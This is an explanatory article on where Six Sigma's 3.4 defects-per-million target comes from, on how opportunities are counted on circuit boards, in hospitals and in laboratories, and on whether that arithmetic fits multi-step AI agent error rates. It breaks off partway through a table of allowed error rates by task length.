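# Six Sigma and defects per million opportunities as a measure of multi-step AI agent work

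## How Six Sigma counts defects and where 3.4 per million comes from

Six Sigma is a set of methods for reducing defects in manufacturing and business processes. Engineers at the electronics company Motorola developed it in the mid-1980s, and over the next decade it spread to General Electric, Honeywell and much of American industry. Its best-known target is 3.4 defects per million opportunities. An opportunity is one chance for something to go wrong, such as a single solder joint on a circuit board.

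Some engineers now apply the same target to AI agents. An agent is an AI model that works on a task through a series of actions, such as searching for a file, editing it, running a program, reading the result or sending a message. Each action is a step, although people define a step differently (a move in a puzzle, one call to the model, one call to a tool, or a whole subtask). A run is one complete attempt at the task. Applying the target means treating every step as an opportunity for a defect and allowing no more than 3.4 steps in a million to go wrong. At least one publication already claims that figure for an agent system.

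Six Sigma appeals as a measure of agent work because small error rates compound over many steps. An agent that gets 99 percent of its steps right completes a hundred steps without error only about 37 percent of the time, if its errors are independent and nothing corrects them. Manufacturers faced the same problem decades ago, and the figure of 3.4 per million came from their solution. They derived it in a stranger way than its precision suggests, and whether it means anything for an agent depends on that derivation.

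### Motorola's problem

In 1981 Motorola's leaders set out to improve quality tenfold in five years, and they soon decided that this would not keep them level with competitors, as Quality Magazine's *leadership for manufacturing in the 21st century* recounts. Bill Smith, a quality engineer at the company, was meanwhile studying how failures in customers' hands related to latent defects, the ones already present in a product when it leaves the factory. He wrote an internal white paper on the subject in 1985 and coined the term "Six Sigma" the same year. These dates come from *Dr. Harry's contributions to Six Sigma*, a timeline on the website of Mikel Harry, the Motorola engineer who worked out much of the statistics. (The timeline exists to document Harry's share of the credit and leans accordingly, but it does list the company's documents year by year.)

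A former colleague recalls in Process Excellence Network's *Motorola, change and the development of Six Sigma* that Smith's managers would not listen to him, so he went directly to the chief executive, Bob Galvin. Harry wrote the first white paper on the method in 1986. In 1987 Motorola formally adopted the goal of becoming ten times better in two years and a hundred times better in four, and reaching Six Sigma by 1992.

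Part of Smith's case was that products had acquired many more parts, and so many more opportunities for failure, according to an article in Quality Digest. When Motorola's business units began reporting quality on the new scale in 1987, they found that their average was about four sigma, which the scale equates with roughly 6,200 defects per million opportunities, or better than 99.3 percent right. For a product with a thousand opportunities, though, that rate implies about six defects per product, and if the defects fall at random, only one product in five hundred has none. The worry about agents is the same, with runs in place of products and steps in place of opportunities.

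### Defects, opportunities and units

A defect is one failure to meet a stated requirement. A single product can contain several, so the number of defects can exceed the number of defective products. The international standard for the method, ISO's *Quantitative methods in process improvement* (2011), uses counts of defects, units surveyed, and "critical to quality characteristics", the features of each unit that have to be right. The last count serves as the number of opportunities per unit. ISO confirmed the standard in January 2022, and it is still in force.

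Suppose an agent that processes invoices makes 200 runs of 50 steps each, and a reviewer checks them all and finds 30 wrong steps. In Six Sigma terms, each run is a unit and each step is an opportunity for a defect.

Defects per unit = defects / units = 30 / 200 = 0.15

Defects per million opportunities (DPMO) = 1,000,000 × defects / (units × opportunities per unit) = 1,000,000 × 30 / (200 × 50) = 3,000

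The DPMO is the per-step error rate, 0.3 percent, multiplied by a million, or 3,000. It depends on how opportunities are counted as much as on the number of errors. If the reviewer decides that every step holds two opportunities, choosing the right tool and giving it the right input, the same 30 defects yield a DPMO of 1,500, even though the agent has not improved. Industries have had to set rules for what counts as an opportunity.

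The other quantity, the sigma level, comes from a different branch of quality engineering, one that dealt in measurements instead of counts.

### From six standard deviations to 3.4

Suppose a machine turns metal shafts to an average diameter of 10.00 millimetres, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread, written with the Greek letter sigma) of 0.01 millimetres. The customer accepts any diameter between 9.94 and 10.06 millimetres. Each limit is 0.06 millimetres, or six standard deviations, from the average, so this is a six sigma process in the original sense.

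If the diameters follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, about one shaft in a billion falls beyond six standard deviations on each side. Both sides together add up to 0.002 per million, the figure Stamatis gives in *static versus dynamic process*. A literal six sigma process therefore has a defect rate about 1,700 times lower than 3.4 per million.

The gap comes from an assumption by Motorola's engineers that the average of a process drifts over time. They allowed for a drift of 1.5 standard deviations toward one of the limits. In the example, the machine's average moves from 10.000 to 10.015 millimetres. The upper limit is then 0.045 millimetres away, or 4.5 standard deviations, and 3.4 per million of a normal distribution lies above that point. The lower limit is now 7.5 standard deviations away, and practically nothing falls below it.

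So the general formula is

DPMO = 1,000,000 × (1 − Φ(sigma level − 1.5))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above its average. For levels one to seven it gives these values:

| Sigma level | Standard deviations left after the drift | DPMO | Free of defects | DPMO on the same side with no drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 691,462 | 30.9% | 158,655 |
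| 2 | 0.5 | 308,538 | 69.1% | 22,750 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 66,807 | 93.3% | 1,350 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 6,210 | 99.38% | 32 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 233 | 99.977% | 0.29 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 3.4 | 99.99966% | 0.001 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 0.019 | 99.9999981% | 0.0000013 |

(At level one the drift carries the average past the limit, hence the minus sign.)

Some published tables differ from this one. Weltman and Swink (2015), in *Numerous Sigma Level Tables Need Correction*, checked more than a hundred books on quality and found 26 with such a table, 19 of which ignored defects on the far side. Including those defects raises the level-two figure from 308,538 to 308,770 defects per million and makes no visible difference at level six. Weltman and Swink say that larger errors could arise if the actual drift is not 1.5 standard deviations or the process does not follow the bell curve.

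### Why 1.5?

Harry recalled on iSixSigma, a website for practitioners, that Smith thought Motorola should require a 50 percent design margin on every key specification. The normal spread of the process (three standard deviations each way) would then fill only half of the permitted range, which puts the limits at six standard deviations. Smith thought a 25 percent margin, which puts the limits at four, was too thin because he believed a typical process could jump by about 1.5 standard deviations, leaving only 2.5. On this account, nobody chose 3.4 as a tolerable rate of failure. A forum thread, *What is the conversion for PPM defects vs. Sigma Equivalents?*, quotes a similar reading of Motorola's document "Our Six Sigma Challenge", in which the process was supposed to produce essentially no defects, and about three per million was the worst that customers would see if the process drifted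 unexpectedly.

That explains why Smith wanted some allowance, but not why it should be 1.5. Defenders of the number have offered several different reasons.

The oldest is tolerance stacking. Suppose a designer stacks four discs, each with a thickness tolerance of 0.1 millimetres either way. In the worst case the stack is off by 0.4 millimetres. If the errors are independent and centred on zero, they partly cancel, and the expected tolerance grows only with the square root of the number of discs, to 0.2. Real stacks tend to do worse than that, because each batch of discs may be a little thick or thin on average. To correct for this, A. Bender proposed in 1962 multiplying the square-root answer by 1.5, which gives 0.3. Harry later drew on the example of a stack of discs, but Bender's 1.5 multiplies a spread, while the Six Sigma 1.5 shifts an average. Dividing six by 1.5 leaves four standard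 deviations, whereas subtracting 1.5 leaves four and a half, and the resulting defect rates differ by a factor of nine. Harry writes in his iSixSigma piece that six sigma in the short term secures four in the long term, which fits the division, though it may only be loose rounding.

Another argument for the 1.5σ shift is that operators can fail to notice a drift of that size. They commonly monitor a process by measuring a few items at intervals, plotting the average on a control chart, and investigating when a point falls outside the chart's limits. With samples of four, the sample average has half the standard deviation of a single item, so the usual limits of three standard deviations are 3σ/√4 = 1.5σ from the center line. *Detecting the process' 1.5 sigma shift* (Stevenson, 2009) reports that Praveen Gupta made this argument in 2006. Davis Bothe's 2002 article in *Quality Engineering*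 had already focused on the shifts such charts miss. If the true average moves by exactly 1.5σ, the next sample has an even chance of falling outside the limits. If it moves by 1σ, the chance is about 16 percent, and the shift takes about six samples to detect on average.

This argument identifies a mechanism and shows how large a drift could go unnoticed for a while, but it doesn't establish the size of actual drifts. It also depends on sampling four items at a time, since a factory that samples nine has limits at 1σ.

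Harry later took a third position. In a piece for iSixSigma, he wrote that the 1.5 is not a literal shift of the average, and that engineers who take it for one are mistaken. He now derived it from sampling error. An engineer who estimates the spread of a process from a small sample may underestimate it, and the 1.5 corrects for the worst case. With thirty measurements, the true standard deviation could be up to 1.49 times the estimate at 99.5 percent confidence. Multiplying three standard deviations by 1.49 gives about 4.5, which is 1.5 more than three. A different sample size or confidence level would give a different number. It is reasonable to suspect that the 1.5 came before its justification, since the justification changed so much while the number stayed the same.

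Stevenson notes that the early Motorola publications cite no process studies to support the shift of 1.5 standard deviations. For his dissertation, he carried out 124 studies at a company that casts and machines parts and assembles them into vehicles. He split each process's history into periods with distinct averages, found the period whose average was furthest from the overall average, and divided that distance by the standard deviation within periods. The mean shift across all the studies was 1.518, but individual results varied widely. The shift was under 1.5 in 78 studies, between 1.51 and 2.25 in 28, and larger in 18, and Stevenson rejected the hypothesis that processes stay within 1.5. The mean also depends on which kinds of process are studied. The 57 studies of turning operations averaged 1.2, while the four studies of warranty data averaged 3.3. A shift measured in standard deviations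 also partly reflects how operators adjust their machines. On one turning job, three operators had similar averages but very different spreads, because one hardly ever adjusted the machine and another adjusted it at every chance.

The statistician Donald Wheeler is much harsher. In *The Problem With Sigma Levels* (2026), he calls the 1.5 sigma shift "spurious" and reports shifts of eight or nine standard deviations in his clients' processes, and one of thirty. In his view, an unpredictable process has no characteristic drift that a fixed allowance could cover. He gives the six sigma defect rate as 6.8 per million because he counts defects beyond 4.5 standard deviations on both sides.

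Stevenson's data make a drift of 1.5 standard deviations a passable guess for a typical machining process at one company, but Wheeler's cases show that the guess can be badly wrong elsewhere. With a drift of 1.0 instead of 1.5, a six sigma process produces 0.29 defects per million, and with a drift of 2.0 it produces 32. Since half a standard deviation either way changes the result about tenfold, the figure of 3.4 is more precise than the evidence supports.

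### An agent's step has no sigma

Even if the assumed drift were well founded, the sigma scale would still need a measured quantity that can drift, such as a diameter. It also needs a specification limit on that quantity and a process stable enough for its average and spread to predict later output. The distance to the limit then provides information that a count of rejects doesn't. A machinist who has measured a few hundred shafts, all of them good, can still tell whether their diameters are near the middle of the allowed range or close to a limit.

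Wheeler doubts that even this justifies stating defect rates in parts per million. He fitted three standard curves to the same 250 measurements. The curves were nearly indistinguishable in the upper tail, but they predicted 1,870, 257 and 39 defects per million beyond a limit about six standard deviations out. None of the measurements fell that far out, so they gave no basis for choosing between the predictions. He calculates that 250 measurements with no defects support only an upper bound of 19,000 per million, and that lowering this bound to 100 per million takes at least 48,000 measurements.

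An agent's step usually offers no quantity to measure. The agent opens either the right file or the wrong one, so there is no distance from a limit to express in standard deviations. (Response time is one exception, because it is measured and a customer can set a limit on it.) The evaluator has only the count of wrong steps and gets the sigma level by reading the table backwards. For the invoice agent, 99.7 percent of steps are right. The point on a bell curve with 99.7 percent of the area below it is 2.75 standard deviations above the average, and adding the conventional 1.5 gives a sigma level of 4.25. This figure only restates the 0.3 percent error rate on another scale, since the agent's work involved no bell curve.

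Practitioners have long worried about mixing defect counts with the 1.5 shift. A quality specialist's 2009 blog post, *more prevaricating about sigma*, describes this unease and credits a paper by the statistician Roger Hoerl with settling it. Hoerl argued that the older measures of process capability left out plain mistakes, and that something like DPMO was needed to capture them. That is a good argument for counting defects, but it doesn't justify translating the count into sigmas.

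Converting a defect rate to a sigma level can also make a process look better than it is. Quality Digest gives the example of customers returning 10 of 400 units as defective. This is 2.5 percent, or 25,000 per million, for which the table gives a sigma level of 3.47. But a process whose limit was actually 3.47 standard deviations from the mean would produce about 0.03 percent defects. Many statisticians regard the difference as undeserved credit, according to the article, which defends the 1.5-sigma shift as an attempt to bring the model closer to reality. For a pass-or-fail count, the statisticians seem to be right, because the shift is meant to predict long-run performance from a short-run measurement, and returned products already show long-run performance. Most online calculators still add 1.5 by default, according to GIGAcalculator, which hosts one, so they label a process observed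 at 4.5 sigma as six sigma.

An agent that errs on 2.5 percent of its steps would complete a hundred steps without an error about 8 percent of the time, yet it would also have a sigma level of 3.47, which sounds like average industrial quality.

Stated without sigmas, the proposal for agents allows one wrong step in about 294,000. This requirement is meaningful but hard to verify. By Wheeler's method for bounding a defect rate when no defects have been found, an agent would have to complete about 1.4 million steps in a row without an error to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its error rate was no higher than 3.4 per million.

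### Rolled throughput yield and the hidden factory

Of the Six Sigma tools, the arithmetic for multi-step processes fits agents most naturally. Rolled throughput yield is the probability that a unit passes every step without a defect or a repair, and it equals the product of the steps' yields. Five operations that each get 98 percent of units right have a rolled throughput yield of 0.98⁵, or 90.4 percent. The invoice agent, at 99.7 percent per step, has a rolled throughput yield of 86 percent over 50 steps.

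The words "or a repair" matter because the finished units don't show how much rework they needed. Suppose inspectors on the five-operation line catch every defect and workers fix every one. Every unit the factory ships is good, so a manager who looks only at shipped units sees nothing wrong, even though nearly a tenth of them needed rework. Quality engineers call the people, machines and time that go into rework the hidden factory, because it produces only corrections and seldom appears in the accounts as a separate cost. Counting repaired units as failures shows how much of this rework there is. The Quality Magazine article calls this measure first pass yield, and its author remembers figures of around 40 percent at home while competitors managed 80 or 90 and made chips at half the American price.

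Besides adding cost, repairs can signal later failures, which is another reason to count them. Smith received a Motorola award in 1986 for showing that early failures in the field correlate with the total number of defects found during manufacture, according to WordDisk's *Bill Smith (Motorola engineer)*. That total includes defects that workers had already fixed. The likeliest explanation is that inspection never catches everything, so a unit in which inspectors found many defects probably holds a few more.

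It is less clear how much of this applies to agents. An agent that writes a faulty line of code, runs the tests, sees the failure and corrects the line may still deliver exactly what the user wanted. Rolled throughput yield counts that run as a failure because it contained a defect, while end-to-end success, the probability that the whole run achieves its goal, counts it as a success. The repair takes some time and computing, and it may also be a sign of trouble elsewhere in the run, as repairs were in Smith's products. But much of an agent's competence is noticing its own mistakes, and a measure that ignores this will understate how often the agent finishes the job. Some errors cannot be undone, such as a message sent by mistake.

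If each step fails independently at a rate of 3.4 DPMO, the probability that a run of n steps contains no defect is (1 − 0.0000034)ⁿ.

| Opportunities in one run | Expected defects per run | Runs free of defects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00034 | 99.97% |
| 1,000 | 0.0034 | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.034 | 96.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.34 | 71% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 3% |

At six sigma quality, or 3.4 errors per million steps, a run longer than about 204,000 steps is more likely than not to contain an error, assuming errors are independent. If every step has to be right, a task of a hundred steps would succeed about 99.97% of the time, but a task of a million steps would succeed only about 3% of the time.

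A more sensible procedure starts with the result someone needs and works back to the error rate each step must meet. *Goal setting with Six Sigma mean shift determination* (2004) does this for an aircraft part with hundreds of laser-drilled holes, setting the target from the number of opportunities, the quality wanted in the finished part, and the drift measured in the actual process. An agent has no drift to measure, so the calculation needs only the number of steps and the share of runs that must be free of errors. If that share is 99 in 100, a 50-step task allows about 200 wrong steps per million, a 1,000-step task about 10, and a million-step task 0.01. The standard target of 3.4 per million is about sixty times stricter than the 50-step task requires and more than three hundred times too lax for the million-step task.

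All these yields also depend on the assumption that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. The DPMO is 3,000 whether the invoice agent's 30 wrong steps are spread across 30 runs, leaving 170 of the 200 runs error-free, or are all in a single run that went wrong early and never recovered, leaving 199 error-free.

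## Counting opportunities on circuit boards and in hospitals

The invoice agent's DPMO fell by half when its reviewer counted two opportunities per step instead of one. Electronics manufacturers had the same problem in the early 1990s, when they started measuring DPMO on printed circuit boards. They had no standard method, the consultant Charles-Henri Mangin recalls in *DPMO*, a trade-magazine article from about 2000. Some factories counted a board's parts, others counted its leads (the metal legs that connect a part to the board), and others counted both. Some also counted the vias, the small plated holes that join one layer of a board to another. Some counted only the defects found at electrical test and left out any that workers had already touched up. These differences made it impossible to compare factories by their DPMO.

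IPC, the electronics industry's trade association, wrote common rules for calculating DPMO. *End-Item DPMO for Printed Circuit Board Assemblies* (2004) covers finished boards, and *In-Process DPMO and Estimated Yield for PCAs*, revised in 2006, covers the separate operations on the assembly line. IPC advertised its rules for finished boards as a way to end confusion, because it seemed that "every company has a unique way of calculating defects".

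### What counts on a board

IPC recognises four kinds of opportunity. Each part on the board is one component opportunity, even a chip with dozens of leads, and the bare board counts as one more. Solder and dots of glue don't count as components. Each part also has one placement opportunity, because the assembler can put it in the wrong position or leave it out. Each point where a part makes an electrical connection, usually a solder joint, is a termination opportunity. Finally, the whole board has one assembly opportunity, which covers cleaning and protective coating no matter how many of these operations the factory runs.

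IPC also limits how many defects are counted. A component with the wrong dimensions and a badly flawed surface counts as one component defect, and a part that is out of position in two directions counts as one placement defect.

Take a board with 200 components and 1,000 solder joints, on which inspectors find one fault per 20 boards, or 0.05 defects per board. The DPMO then depends on what counts as an opportunity:

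| What counts as an opportunity | Opportunities per board | DPMO | Sigma level |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole board | 1 | 50,000 | 3.1 |
| Each component | 200 | 250 | 5.0 |
| Each component and each solder joint | 1,200 | 42 | 5.4 |
| IPC's full count | 1,402 | 36 | 5.5 |

(IPC's count is 201 components including the bare board, 200 placements, 1,000 terminations and one assembly opportunity. Mangin prefers the simpler rule of components plus joints, which gives 42.)

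The boards are the same in every row. The factory could reach 3.4 DPMO without fixing anything if it counted about 14,700 opportunities on each board, roughly ten times as many as IPC counts. An engineer could probably find that many by counting each possible defect separately. A solder joint, for example, can have too much solder, too little, a crack, a void or a bridge to its neighbour.

The choice of opportunity doesn't change the number of working boards. If each faulty board has one fault, 19 boards in 20 have none, and the yield formula gives about 95 percent from any row of the table because a larger number of opportunities exactly offsets the lower defect rate. Defects per board is therefore enough to estimate how many boards will work.

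Mangin's reason for counting opportunities is that yield penalises complicated products. Two factories might both run at 51 DPMO, one making boards with 1,000 opportunities and the other making boards with 5,000. About 95 percent of the simple boards would be free of defects, but only 77 percent of the complicated ones. A manager who judged the factories by yield would blame the second for making a harder product. Dividing defects by opportunities removes that unfairness, provided that both factories count opportunities in the same way.

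### Padding the count

Mangin says plainly that people can cheat by counting too few defects or too many opportunities, since either lowers the DPMO. Most of the detailed rules can be understood as ways to prevent one or the other.

One defence is to count only things that can fail on their own. A forty-lead chip counts as one component, since it is either damaged or not, but its forty joints count as forty terminations because any of them can fail while the rest are fine. Mangin lets engineers count glue dots when they analyse the gluing operation, but not in the total for the board. He also counts a fault only once if one inspector calls it a bent lead and another calls it open solder.

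Defects on a circuit board are only approximately independent, though. A misplaced chip can spoil a whole row of joints, and IPC tells inspectors to report every defect they find, even if an earlier, uncaught defect may have caused the others. Inspectors can therefore count one mistake several times. This is sensible when engineers want to trace each defect to its origin, but it causes problems for anyone who multiplies the rates together as if each joint failed independently.

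Another defence is to count only what matters to the customer. The ISO standard does this through its "critical to quality characteristics", and IPC does it by referring to the industry's acceptance standards, so that damage to a component is a defect only if it exceeds the permitted limits or makes the part unusable. Looser definitions are easy to find. The documentation for one factory-software package, FactoryLogix's *DPMO and opportunity count methodologies*, describes an opportunity as any part or process that could possibly fail to meet the criteria. An engineer who took "any process" literally could add an opportunity for every wash and every pass through an oven, which IPC folds into one. (The software itself calculates DPMO by both of IPC's methods.)

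DPMO also depends on whether uninspected boards are counted. Suppose the factory in the example builds 10,000 boards, inspects 500 of them and finds 25 faults. Under IPC's rule, only inspected boards contribute opportunities, so the result is 36 DPMO, as before. If the factory divides by the opportunities on all 10,000 boards instead, it treats the 9,500 uninspected boards as perfect and gets 1.8 DPMO, which is low enough to claim better than six sigma.

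IPC also assumes that inspectors catch every defect on the boards they inspect. No factory manages that, and IPC advises care when comparing a line that uses human inspectors with one that uses automated vision. An inspector who misses half the faults halves the DPMO, so the factory with worse inspection gets a better score. The rate for finished boards also leaves out every fault that workers found and repaired earlier on the line. Those repairs are another example of the hidden factory, and they are the reason IPC has separate rules for measuring in-process defects.

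Mangin gives a real case that he considers among the best in the industry. Inspectors found 294 defects on 1,080 boards with 5,314 opportunities each, which works out to 51 DPMO and a yield of 76.2 percent before touch-up. Mangin thinks the yield misrepresents an excellent process. He is probably right about the soldering, but nearly a quarter of the boards still needed repair, and the yield would have been more informative than DPMO to the people repairing them.

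The same case has a less obvious problem. Manual assembly, the part of the job that people did by hand, ran at more than 5,000 DPMO, when the best factories kept it under 1,300. It caused 22 percent of all the defects. Those numbers imply that manual assembly supplied no more than about a dozen of the 5,314 opportunities on each board. Nobody padded anything, and yet thousands of nearly perfect solder joints brought the average down so far that the worst operation on the line almost disappeared into it. (An agent's log, with hundreds of trivial file reads around a few hard decisions, invites the same dilution.)

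### Deaths, missed drugs and transfusions

Hospitals have no equivalent of IPC's rules, but people began applying the Six Sigma scale to medicine anyway. The best-known early attempt, Chassin's *Is Health Care Ready for Six Sigma Quality* (1998), compared Motorola and General Electric's target of 3.4 defects per million with American health care, where quality problems often affected between a fifth and a half of cases, or 200,000 to 500,000 per million. These problems included unnecessary treatment, missed chances to use effective care, and preventable errors that injure patients.

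In a typical example from the National Academies' *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), only 21 percent of 3,737 Medicare heart-attack patients eligible for beta blockers, drugs that reduce the strain on the heart, received them within 90 days. If each eligible patient is one opportunity and each patient who did not receive the drug is one defect, this is 790,000 defects per million opportunities, or a sigma level of 0.7 on the Six Sigma scale.

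The heart study's figure is damning and legitimate, but it isn't directly comparable with Motorola's. Motorola divided by all the places where a product could go wrong, while the heart study divides by patients, which is like treating a whole circuit board as one opportunity. If someone scored a hospital stay the way IPC scores a board, counting every dose, reading and handover as an opportunity, the stay would have a far lower DPMO even if the patients fared no better.

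Anaesthesia is usually cited as the exception in medicine, the one part that has come close to six sigma. Luchsinger and Pexton (2004) reported in *HRO is Key Concept for Health Care* that deaths from anaesthesia had fallen from 1 in 10,000 anaesthetics to 1 in 250,000, and converted the newer rate of four per million to a sigma level of 5.97. (Both worked for GE Healthcare, and their article recommends Six Sigma to hospitals.) The opportunity here is one anaesthetic and the defect is a death, so a patient who gets the wrong dose and recovers counts as a success.

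The anaesthesia figure of four per million counts deaths, while the beta blocker figure of 790,000 per million counts patients who missed the drug. Most patients who miss a beta blocker survive, and most errors in the operating theatre aren't fatal. A fair comparison would count either deaths or departures from proper care for both, and would surely show a much smaller gap.

Even with deaths as the only defect, someone has to decide which deaths to blame on the anaesthetic. Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, reviewed the literature and found rates of anaesthesia-related death ranging from 1 in 1,388 to 1 in 85,708. Definitions differed from study to study: some investigators counted only deaths during the operation, and others counted deaths up to 30 days later. Lagasse then analysed 184,472 anaesthetics at two hospital networks between 1992 and 1999, where committees of anaesthetists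 had reviewed every death during a procedure or in the two days after it. His counts give these rates:

| What counts as a defect | Deaths | Per million anaesthetics | Sigma level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any death during the procedure or within two days | 347 | 1,881 | 4.4 |
| Death to which an anaesthetist's error contributed | 14 | 76 | 5.3 |
| Death to which such an error made a major contribution | 4 | 22 | 5.6 |

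In this table, unlike the circuit-board one, the number of opportunities stays the same, and the sigma level rises by more than one because the definition of a defect narrows. None of the rows comes near four per million. Lagasse suspected that the well-known figure of one death in 200,000 to 300,000 anaesthetics came from a study that counted only deaths due solely to anaesthesia in fairly healthy patients. ECRI's *Studies Show Dramatic Improvement in Surgery- and Anesthesia-Related Mortality* (2012) summarises a later review of 87 studies, which put anaesthesia-related deaths at 34 per million in the 1990s and 2000s, a tenth of the 1970s rate but still ten times the six sigma rate.

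Sometimes nobody has counted the opportunities. A reviewer in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *From the Literature* describes a study that took its deaths from a Massachusetts malpractice insurer, which had 31 claims over about eight years. Insurers don't record uneventful operations, so the study's author assumed that each insured anaesthetist gave 800 anaesthetics a year. That gave a total of 1,920,000 anaesthetics and a rate of 16 deaths per million. An average of 600 a year would have given a rate of about 22. The reviewer wrote that this "is not good epidemiology".

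A MediaLab training course pads the count of opportunities for error in blood transfusion. It takes 52 transfusion-related deaths reported to American regulators in a year and about 30 million units of blood, then multiplies the units by three because things can go wrong before, during or after laboratory testing. The result is 0.58 DPMO and a sigma level of 6.36. Without the multiplication, the rate is 1.7 and the level about 6.1, which still beats the Six Sigma target. But nothing in the data justifies multiplying by three rather than by one or ten, since the course counts only deaths at the end, not failures at each stage.

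### Laboratories, lost bags and aeroplanes

Medical laboratories adopted the sigma scale more eagerly than the rest of medicine. *Evaluating laboratory performance on quality indicators with the six sigma scale* (Nevalainen, 2000) converted routine laboratory quality data and results from national surveys by the College of American Pathologists into defects per million. The conversion was meant as much to change how people saw errors as to measure them. Laboratories usually report errors as percentages, which look harmless when they are small, but the same rates in defects per million showed plenty of room for improvement.

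For example, Acute Care Testing's *A Six Sigma primer* lists timing errors at 24.4 percent, or 244,000 per million, a sigma level of 2.20. Each opportunity is presumably a test or specimen that somebody had to time. This seems a reasonable use of the scale within one laboratory, because the count is simple and a manager can repeat it next year to see whether errors have gone down.

The primer repeats two of Nevalainen's benchmarks: airlines mishandle 0.4 percent of baggage, which is 4.15 sigma, and they have 0.43 deaths per million passenger miles, which is better than six sigma. Such comparisons are problematic because a lost bag, a mistimed blood test and a dead passenger are very different defects, and a passenger mile is a very small opportunity. A longer flight would count as more opportunities even if most of the danger lay in taking off and landing.

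The airline figure can't be right as it stands, either. A 1,000-mile flight with 100 people aboard covers 100,000 passenger miles, so at 0.43 deaths per million passenger miles, one passenger would die on every 23 such flights. Most likely, somebody attached the wrong unit. *Reducing errors in medicine* (Berwick and Leape, 1999) gives 0.27 fatalities per million aircraft departures for American airlines in the early 1990s, which is close enough to suggest that 0.43 was also a rate per million departures or something similar. The mistake may have survived because people can look up a sigma level without knowing the unit.

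*Use of Six Sigma and Toyota Production System in Health Care Quality* (Buchanan, 2006) drops the unit from the airline death rate and gives it simply as 0.4 DPMO, next to 4,000 for baggage and 500,000 for many health care processes. It concludes that a medical error is clearly more likely than a lost bag. That may be true, but these numbers can't establish it, because the 500,000 describes the worst-performing processes in medicine and the 4,000 is an average for a single task.

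Laboratories do have one use for sigma that survives the objections in the previous section. An analyser that measures blood glucose produces a number, regulators set a limit on how far that number may be from the truth, and technicians can test the same control sample over and over. They can then calculate

sigma level = (allowable error − average error) / standard deviation

with all three as percentages of the true value. If the allowable error is 10 percent, and the analyser reads 1 percent high on average with a standard deviation of 1.5 percent, the level is six. This is the machinist's kind of sigma, a distance to a limit, and it provides a warning before any result is actually wrong. The 2.20 for timing errors, by contrast, comes from a count of mistakes and the conventional extra 1.5. The two are equivalent only if the analyser drifts by another 1.5 standard deviations on top of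 the average error that technicians have already measured and subtracted.

The training company Westgard mixes the kinds. It says many laboratory processes can reach six sigma, including the clerical ones before and after the analysis, and cites a study in which a third of 15 quality indicators did. Even specialists who like the method disagree about the calculation. Oosterhuis and Coskun write in the subtitle of *Sigma metrics in laboratory medicine revisited* that laboratories are "on the right road with the wrong map".

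### When two figures are comparable

Two DPMO figures can be compared if the people who produced them used the same counting rule, inspected every opportunity they counted, and counted similar opportunities. A shared rule is not enough, because opportunities with the same name can differ greatly in difficulty.

In Lagasse's data, about 93 in a million of the healthiest patients died during the procedure or within two days. Among patients whom doctors did not expect to live another day, with or without the operation, the rate was about 220,000 in a million. Each patient in both groups counted as one opportunity, under the same rule and the same system of review. A hospital that accepted more dying patients than its neighbour would have a much worse DPMO, even if its anaesthetists were better.

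Johnstone, Hendrickson and colleagues (2003), in *Ancillary services in the health care industry*, found a similar spread at a naval hospital in San Diego. The error rates of its supporting services, converted to DPMO, ranged from 21.5 to 420,000. They noticed that the rates varied with the biological complexity of the work, so ranking the services by sigma level would partly rank them by how hard their work was.

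This problem affects even circuit boards to some extent. IPC cautions users against comparing one manufacturer's figures with another's, because their boards may differ in complexity and because one figure may rest on far more data. The amount of data matters more as quality improves. At 3.4 DPMO, the board with 1,402 opportunities would average one defect in about 210 boards, so a hundred flawless boards in a row would prove very little. Large manufacturers can make enough boards to overcome this. A column in I-Connect007 cites a study by Stig Oresjo of 15 companies and more than 325,000 boards, with over a billion solder joints. At that scale, even six sigma soldering would produce thousands of defects.

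When these conditions aren't met, a rough comparison may still be possible if the differences are big enough. In *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care*, Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues (2005) point out that civil airlines measure accidents per million departures and air forces measure them per flight hour, while road-safety statistics often use miles, which makes driving look safer than it is. They compare all activities by catastrophes per exposure, and claim only to rank them, not to measure them exactly. Climbers who repeatedly attempt the highest Himalayan peaks face a risk of death above 1 in 30, surgery has a rate of fatal mishaps near 1 in 10,000, and the rate for airlines is below 1 in a million. A tenfold error in any of these rates wouldn't change the ranking, but it could make a process with 34 defects per million appear to have 3.4, which is the six sigma target.

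## The running-sum experiment: whether each step fails at the same rate

In March 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun, of New York University and Meta, brought a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" to a debate on language models. An autoregressive model writes its output one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose every new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens then stays correct with probability

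P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

which falls exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun repeated the formula in a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), where he called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to PPC Land, a trade news site, he was still making the claim in September 2025.

This is the formula for rolled throughput yield, with tokens in place of factory operations. Anyone who sets a DPMO target for an agent relies on the same formula, with steps in place of tokens. The formula holds only if every step has the same chance of error, whatever happened earlier, and no error is later corrected.

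Dropping the assumption that errors are never corrected changes the result greatly. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether it describes language models that work with a checker, and proposes comparing it with a model in which a run can go off track and return. Suppose an agent goes off track at 1 percent of steps and, once off, has an even chance of recovering at each step. After a thousand steps or a million, it has about a 98 percent chance of being on track (0.5 / 0.51). Without recovery, its chance after a thousand steps would be about 0.004 percent.

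### From an error rate to a task length

If both assumptions do hold, the formula gives the longest task an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s:

(1 − e)ⁿ = s

n = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

When the per-step error rate e is small, ln(1 − e) is about −e, so the highest error rate at which a task of n steps still succeeds with probability s is about −ln(s)/n. For 99 percent success, this is about 0.01/n.

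| Steps in the task | DPMO allowed for 50% success | DPMO allowed for 80% success | DPMO allowed for 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,900 | 2,230 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 69 | 22 | 1 |

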